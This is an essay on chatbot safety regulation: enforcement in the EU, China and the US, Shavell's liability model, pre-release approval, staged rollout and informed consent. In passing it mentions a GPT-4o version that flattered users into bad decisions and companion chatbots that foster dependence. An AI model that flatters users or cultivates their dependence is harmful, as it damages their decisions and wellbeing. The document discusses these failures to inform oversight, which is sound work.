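The EU's AI Act requires little of an ordinary chatbot before release. Since August 2026 its maker must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned systems that manipulate people or exploit weaknesses such as age or disability in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, which could cover the worst companion chatbots. Suppliers of general-purpose models have their own duties, and those with the most powerful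 models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act's full requirements for assessment before release and monitoring afterwards apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A homework helper that only gives hints is probably not high-risk, but one that a school used to grade pupils could be.

### Enforcement so far

China has published the most enforcement figures, but they give little information about companion chatbots. Its internet regulator began a campaign against misuse of AI in April 2026. By early July, the regulator had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026, in Chinese). The campaign's targets included missing model filings and weak content filters. Huawei's app store added a special check on whether generative AI apps had completed their filings.

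In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported action against more than 2,400 websites and apps, 49,000 accounts and 5.61 million pieces of content. The stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo were also rechecking apps they had already listed, so a listing there is no longer permanent. The later phase had different targets, such as false information and impersonation, so the lower number of products does not mean that AI services had improved since July. Neither figure separates violations of the companion measures from other violations. Both count what officials did, so they don't measure whether fewer users became dependent or came to harm.

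The United States has even fewer results so far. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of companion chatbots. Just Security reported nearly a year later that the inquiry had not led to a rule, settlement or enforcement action. Oregon's and Washington's laws on these chatbots do not take effect until January 2027, and courts cannot apply most of SB 1119 until July.

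SB 243 should produce the first regular figures from California. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. If a company's number doubles, more of its users may be in danger, or the company may only be showing helplines more readily. To tell these apart, the state would also need the number of users and the classifier's error rates.

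## How to divide effort between approval and later controls

The homework helper's ten employees can't test, monitor and repair everything at once. An extra month of testing before launch makes pupils wait a month longer for help, and employees who are writing test questions can't check alarms. Legislators face a similar choice when they decide how much to demand of operators before and after release. The right division depends mostly on how bad the harm is, how soon someone would notice it, and who would bear it.

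### Rules before release and lawsuits after harm

The standard economic analysis of this choice is Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which compares rules that a company must follow before anything goes wrong with lawsuits that make it pay afterwards. Pre-deployment approval is a rule of the first kind, while the prospect of a lawsuit gives an operator a reason to monitor its product and fix it after release. In this analysis, the choice depends on four things: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

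Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put part of this into mathematics. Let *x* be what an operator spends on precautions, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm an accident does. Society does best if the operator minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

But an operator with assets *y*, whose victims sue with probability *q*, will save the most money by minimising

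*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

A company that weighs safety spending against the damages it expects to pay will therefore spend too little if some victims don't sue, or if it owns less than the harm it could do. Suppose an evening crisis team would cost the homework helper's company $300,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of a $10 million harm by five percentage points. The team would prevent $500,000 in expected harm a year. But if the company has $1 million and half of victims sue, the team would save it only $25,000 a year in expected damages (0.05 × 0.5 × $1 million).

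Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) explains that courts can make up for missing lawsuits by raising the damages in the cases they do hear. Higher damages have no effect on a company that has already lost everything it owns. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that this is a practical problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blames its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company lists more than 200 creditors, and Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Disney is opening the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million. Families with claims against the company may have to share whatever the sale brings in.

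A regulator writing rules seldom knows how risky each company is, so it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for a recipe chatbot and too lenient for a companion chatbot. In Shavell's model, it is usually best to use both rules and lawsuits. The standard can then be lower than if rules were used alone, because the fear of lawsuits pushes riskier companies to do more than the standard requires. If companies are too poor or too rarely sued for that fear to matter, regulators have to rely entirely on the standard.

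Small chatbot companies probably have little money and are rarely sued, so lawsuits probably deter them least, yet SB 1119 temporarily exempts them from audits. Legislators could instead require small operators to carry liability insurance. An insurer that can observe how careful an operator is will charge careless operators more, and will probably want to see some evidence before selling a policy.

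### What an approval system needs

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. A company that needs the regulator's permission will test more than it otherwise would, and will behave well in the hope of getting its next product approved. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) also supports requiring approval before release, arguing that drug companies obey the rules because they can't enter the market otherwise, whereas rich technology companies often treat fines as a routine expense.

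Drugs suit this system unusually well. The regulator can identify the molecule and knows who is running trials. Doctors already know many of the ways a drug can hurt people, such as liver damage, and how to measure them. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the most advanced AI models meet these conditions yet, because developers and others can modify them in many ways and nobody can list the possible harms. These problems are worse for chatbots built on those models, since operators modify them further.

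Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible. From 1906 the US government could inspect drugs on the market and remove them, but it began reviewing new drugs before sale only in the 1930s, when pharmacology had advanced and there had been crises to learn from. Chatbot regulators could follow the same order and use what monitoring finds to decide what an approval review should test. The drawback, which Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that the worst harm may happen while everyone is still learning.

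Regulators also can't rely on companies' promises to study a product later, because a company has much less reason to hurry once the product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

These arguments support requiring approval before release when the harm is severe or irreversible, when it would take a long time to notice, or when the operator could not pay for it. They support relying on later controls when nobody can predict how people will use the product, when problems show up quickly, and when the operator can easily undo them. Many chatbots meet conditions from both lists. A health chatbot, for example, may have users nobody expected and give one of them fatal advice.

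### Counting exposures

A simple model shows how the speed of detection changes the value of a gate. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and a new version contains a fault that causes a harmful reply in one of every 100,000. About 100 conversations a day then go wrong. A gate that catches this fault 60% of the time changes the expected total as follows:

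| | Found and fixed in 7 days | Found and fixed in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Without a gate | 700 | 6,000 |
| With a gate | 280 | 2,400 |
| Prevented by the gate | 420 | 3,600 |

The gate prevents more harm when monitoring is slow. But an operator with neither a gate nor fast monitoring would prevent more harm by improving its monitoring, because fixing the fault in 7 days instead of 60 prevents 5,300 harmful conversations, while the gate prevents 3,600. The two controls also complement each other less well than the table suggests, because a fault that is hard to find in tests, such as a tendency to make users dependent, is often hard to find after release too. The gate is therefore weakest against some of the faults that last longest.

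The operator would need about 92,000 random test conversations for a 60% chance of triggering the fault (1 − 0.99999<sup>92,000</sup> ≈ 0.60), and would also have to recognise the bad reply. The public has that many conversations with this chatbot in about 13 minutes.

Testing also delays whatever good the product does. Let *g* be the chance that the gate catches the fault, *r* the share of conversations the fault affects, *T* the days it would last, *H* the harm in each affected conversation, *D* the days of delay, and *B* the benefit of an ordinary conversation. The number of conversations a day is the same on both sides and cancels out, so the gate does more good than harm when

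*g* × *r* × *T* × *H* > *D* × *B*

A two-week delay is justified only if a harmful conversation does about 330,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one does good, assuming monitoring takes 7 days, or about 39,000 times as much if it takes 60. The harm from a reply that contributes to a suicide could easily exceed both thresholds, but a wrong answer about the boiling point of ethanol meets neither. If a typical release has ten such faults, the thresholds are a tenth as high. They are also lower for most updates, because users can keep using the old version during the delay and lose only the improvement. The exception is an update that repairs a dangerous fault, since delaying it prolongs the danger.

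### Three products

The homework helper has about 67,000 conversations a day, so the same kind of fault would affect two pupils every three days, or about 40 in two months. If the fault is a confusing explanation of percentages, a teacher can correct it, and delaying the launch past the start of the school year would do pupils more harm. The operator should delay the launch for failures that could seriously hurt a child, such as a bad reply to a suicidal pupil, and fix most of the others as they appear.

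A companion chatbot for teenagers has nearly every feature that favours an approval gate. Dependence can take months to notice, withdrawing the product hurts the people who rely on it, and the operator may be a startup with little money. But ordinary tests are poor at detecting dependence. In the model, a fault that lasts 180 days affects 18,000 conversations, and a gate that catches it only 10% of the time prevents 1,800 of them on average.

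The operator needs a months-long trial with consenting teenagers and parents, since more test conversations would not help much. The operator should also leave out romantic role-play and unprompted messages from the start. Given the results of the British experiment on warm models, most teenagers would probably lose little from the delay, though isolated ones may lose more.

A therapy chatbot is the hardest of the three because both the harm and the benefit can be large. It still fits an approval system fairly well, since it has a defined purpose, known dangers and a result that researchers can measure with a standard questionnaire. Suppose 10,000 people are on a waiting list, and the chatbot would help 500 of them recover but seriously harm five. A six-month trial would show how to prevent four of those five cases. Delaying the launch for the trial would spare four people serious harm, but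 500 people would recover six months later. Most people would accept the delay if the four would otherwise have died, but not if they would have had a bad month. The operator can still help some people immediately by recruiting the trial's participants from the waiting list, with clinicians looking after them.

### Releasing in stages

That is a form of staged release, in which an operator admits a few users, measures what happens, and admits more only if the results are good enough. In 2022 OpenAI described its early private betas and pilots this way. It also limited how much each customer could use a model and applied what it learned before larger launches.

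The size of each step matters more than the size of the first group. After *n* conversations without a serious failure, the true rate could still be 3/*n*. If the next stage is *k* times as large, it could therefore contain up to about

*k* × *n* × 3/*n* = 3*k*

serious failures. A tenfold expansion could bring 30 and a doubling only six, whatever the size of the earlier stage. An operator worried about suicide should expand in small steps, while one worried about spelling mistakes can take large ones.

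For the homework helper, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What to measure before the next stage |
|---|---|
| 100 pupils for a month | Common failures, unexpected uses, and whether a test alert reaches a parent's phone |
| 2,000 pupils for a term | How many pupils show distress, what share of alarms are right, and how long staff take to notice and fix a planted fault |
| 20,000 pupils for two terms | Rarer failures, what happens to the heaviest users, and how pupils compare with others still waiting to join |
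| All 200,000 pupils | The same things on a schedule, with a return to an earlier stage after a major change |

The planted fault should be harmless, such as a wrong date for a battle. Timing the staff's response lets the operator measure *T* instead of guessing it. Pupils still waiting make a useful comparison group if the operator chooses at random who joins first, because the two groups should then differ only in whether they have the helper.

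Each stage of a release has to last as long as the harm takes to develop. A million conversations in one week would reveal a rare bad answer but not a pupil who slowly stops seeing friends. The operator should write down beforehand what result would stop the expansion, and someone outside the company should ideally check it. Staged release can work better than a promise of later studies, because a company that wants more users has to finish the measurements first.

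### What advocates and companies want

Allie Maloney of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants Congress to impose a duty of care that would require companies to take precautions "in chatbot design, development, and operation" against foreseeable harm to minors, test for it, and publish the results. She calls this "Prevention First, Accountability as a Backstop", which is close to the combination Shavell's model recommends. She argues that under such a law OpenAI would probably have caught the weaknesses of ChatGPT for Teens before launch. This is believable because the failures were common enough for outside testers to find. It is less clear that a duty of care would reveal harms that develop over months.

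Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, cares more about who does the testing. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) writes that "AI chatbot providers run safety tests themselves and ask us to trust them." Social media companies let researchers see their data for a while, then withdrew access when they chose. Belli prefers the European approach to food, in which the law defines "safe" and public inspectors take their own samples. Chatbots need public inspection more than social media did, because outsiders can't see other people's conversations. But chatbot inspectors would have no agreed measure of unhealthy attachment, whereas food inspectors know which bacteria to look for.

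The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) and four other business groups opposed an early draft of SB 1119 unless legislators amended it. They wrote that what counts as severe emotional harm "can be highly subjective", and that audits under European law had trapped companies in "a continuous loop of auditing" that cost millions of dollars. The draft also required companies to assess new chatbots with data from actual use, and the groups asked how a company could do this before anyone had used the chatbot.

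The last objection is right about approval that allows full release all at once, and staged release answers it. The complaint about vagueness is also fair, but a regulator could address it with narrower requirements, such as a minimum share of suicidal messages that must receive a proper reply. The groups add that even academics who have spent their careers studying the effects of technology have not reached clear conclusions, but if that is true, the companies can't know that their products are harmless either.

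They also warn in their letter that if companies must publish risk assessments, they will write less candid ones, for fear of supplying "fodder for litigation". Economic theory gives this some support. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can investigate harm before release and a regulator that can do so only afterwards. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown and fines those whose harm is proven, a firm that investigates early may only expose itself to a fine. The model covers products that are hard to modify, whereas chatbot operators can often fix the faults they find, so they have more reason to look. Still, the law should treat an operator that found and fixed a fault more favourably than one that never checked.

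Other critics object to gates altogether. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that startups and university laboratories can't survive delays that large companies can. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the White House's use of export controls in 2026 led Anthropic to shut down its Claude Fable model for weeks. Cato says of such models that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". That dispute was about national security, not companion chatbots, and Cato gives mainly the companies' side. But its narrower point applies to any gate: operators need to know the standard, get reasons for a refusal and be able to appeal.

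OpenAI defends learning from release by saying that experience with real users taught it about safety and misuse "far more than would have been possible through research alone". The unexpected spam about dubious medicines supports this. But the argument justifies only as much release as is needed to learn something, so if 2,000 users would be enough to reveal a fault, it gives no reason to expose 200 million.

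### Whether the public becomes the test subject

Critics say that a company that learns from release is experimenting on the public. Medical researchers must tell participants about the risks, let them leave, and stop the trial if it is hurting people. ChatGPT users did not agree to test whether the April 2025 version of GPT-4o would flatter them into bad decisions.

A company could answer that makers learn something from every new product, and that dangers of drugs are also discovered after approval. Refusing to release anything until it is fully understood would also hurt people, such as those waiting for therapy. This is a good answer when the company has done the tests it reasonably could, users know the product is new, and any harm is small and easy to reverse.

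It is a poor answer when the company could have found the fault cheaply beforehand. It also works badly for children and people in a crisis, who can't be expected to weigh the risk. It doesn't work at all for people who never used the product, such as the victims at Tumbler Ridge, who had not agreed to any risk.

Operators can answer much of the objection by treating the early stages as the trials they are. The company should send the homework helper's first 2,000 families a short letter explaining that the product is new, what could go wrong and who reads the conversations, rather than bury this in the terms of service. Families should be able to leave without losing their child's work. Afterwards the company should tell them what it found, including the bad results, and help anyone the product hurt.

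### Whether approval protects an operator in court

Passing a review usually won't protect an operator in an ordinary American negligence case. The operator has to pay if it took less care than it should have, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that judges and juries define that standard. They may treat an approval, or compliance with a statute, as evidence of care and still decide that a careful company would have done more. For example, Apple's approval of the homework helper after a few messages about photosynthesis would be weak evidence of care in a case about a suicidal pupil.

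Approval is also not evidence of what the operator did later. In Raine v. OpenAI, much of the argument concerns messages that OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged while Adam Raine was using ChatGPT. An operator's own risk assessment can even be used against the operator if it shows that the company knew of a danger and did nothing.

*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) mentions that FDA approval in Class III, the category for the riskiest medical devices, could shield a company from certain claims. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full premarket approval bars most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. Patients can still sue a maker that broke the FDA's rules. The easier route of substantial equivalence generally gives no such protection. A therapy chatbot would therefore need full premarket approval to get this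 protection, and a homework helper or an ordinary companion chatbot can't get it at all.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) concludes that the law should block lawsuits over activities that bring large benefits to others, because the fear of being sued would discourage those activities, and should allow lawsuits where those benefits are small. On this reasoning, a therapy chatbot that has shortened waiting lists in a good trial has a better claim to protection from lawsuits than a companion chatbot that mainly keeps its users talking.

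The shield also makes more sense for a device that stays the same than for a chatbot that changes every few months. If legislators give a therapy chatbot this protection, it should cover only the version the regulator examined and the changes in an agreed plan, and an operator that stops monitoring its patients should lose it.
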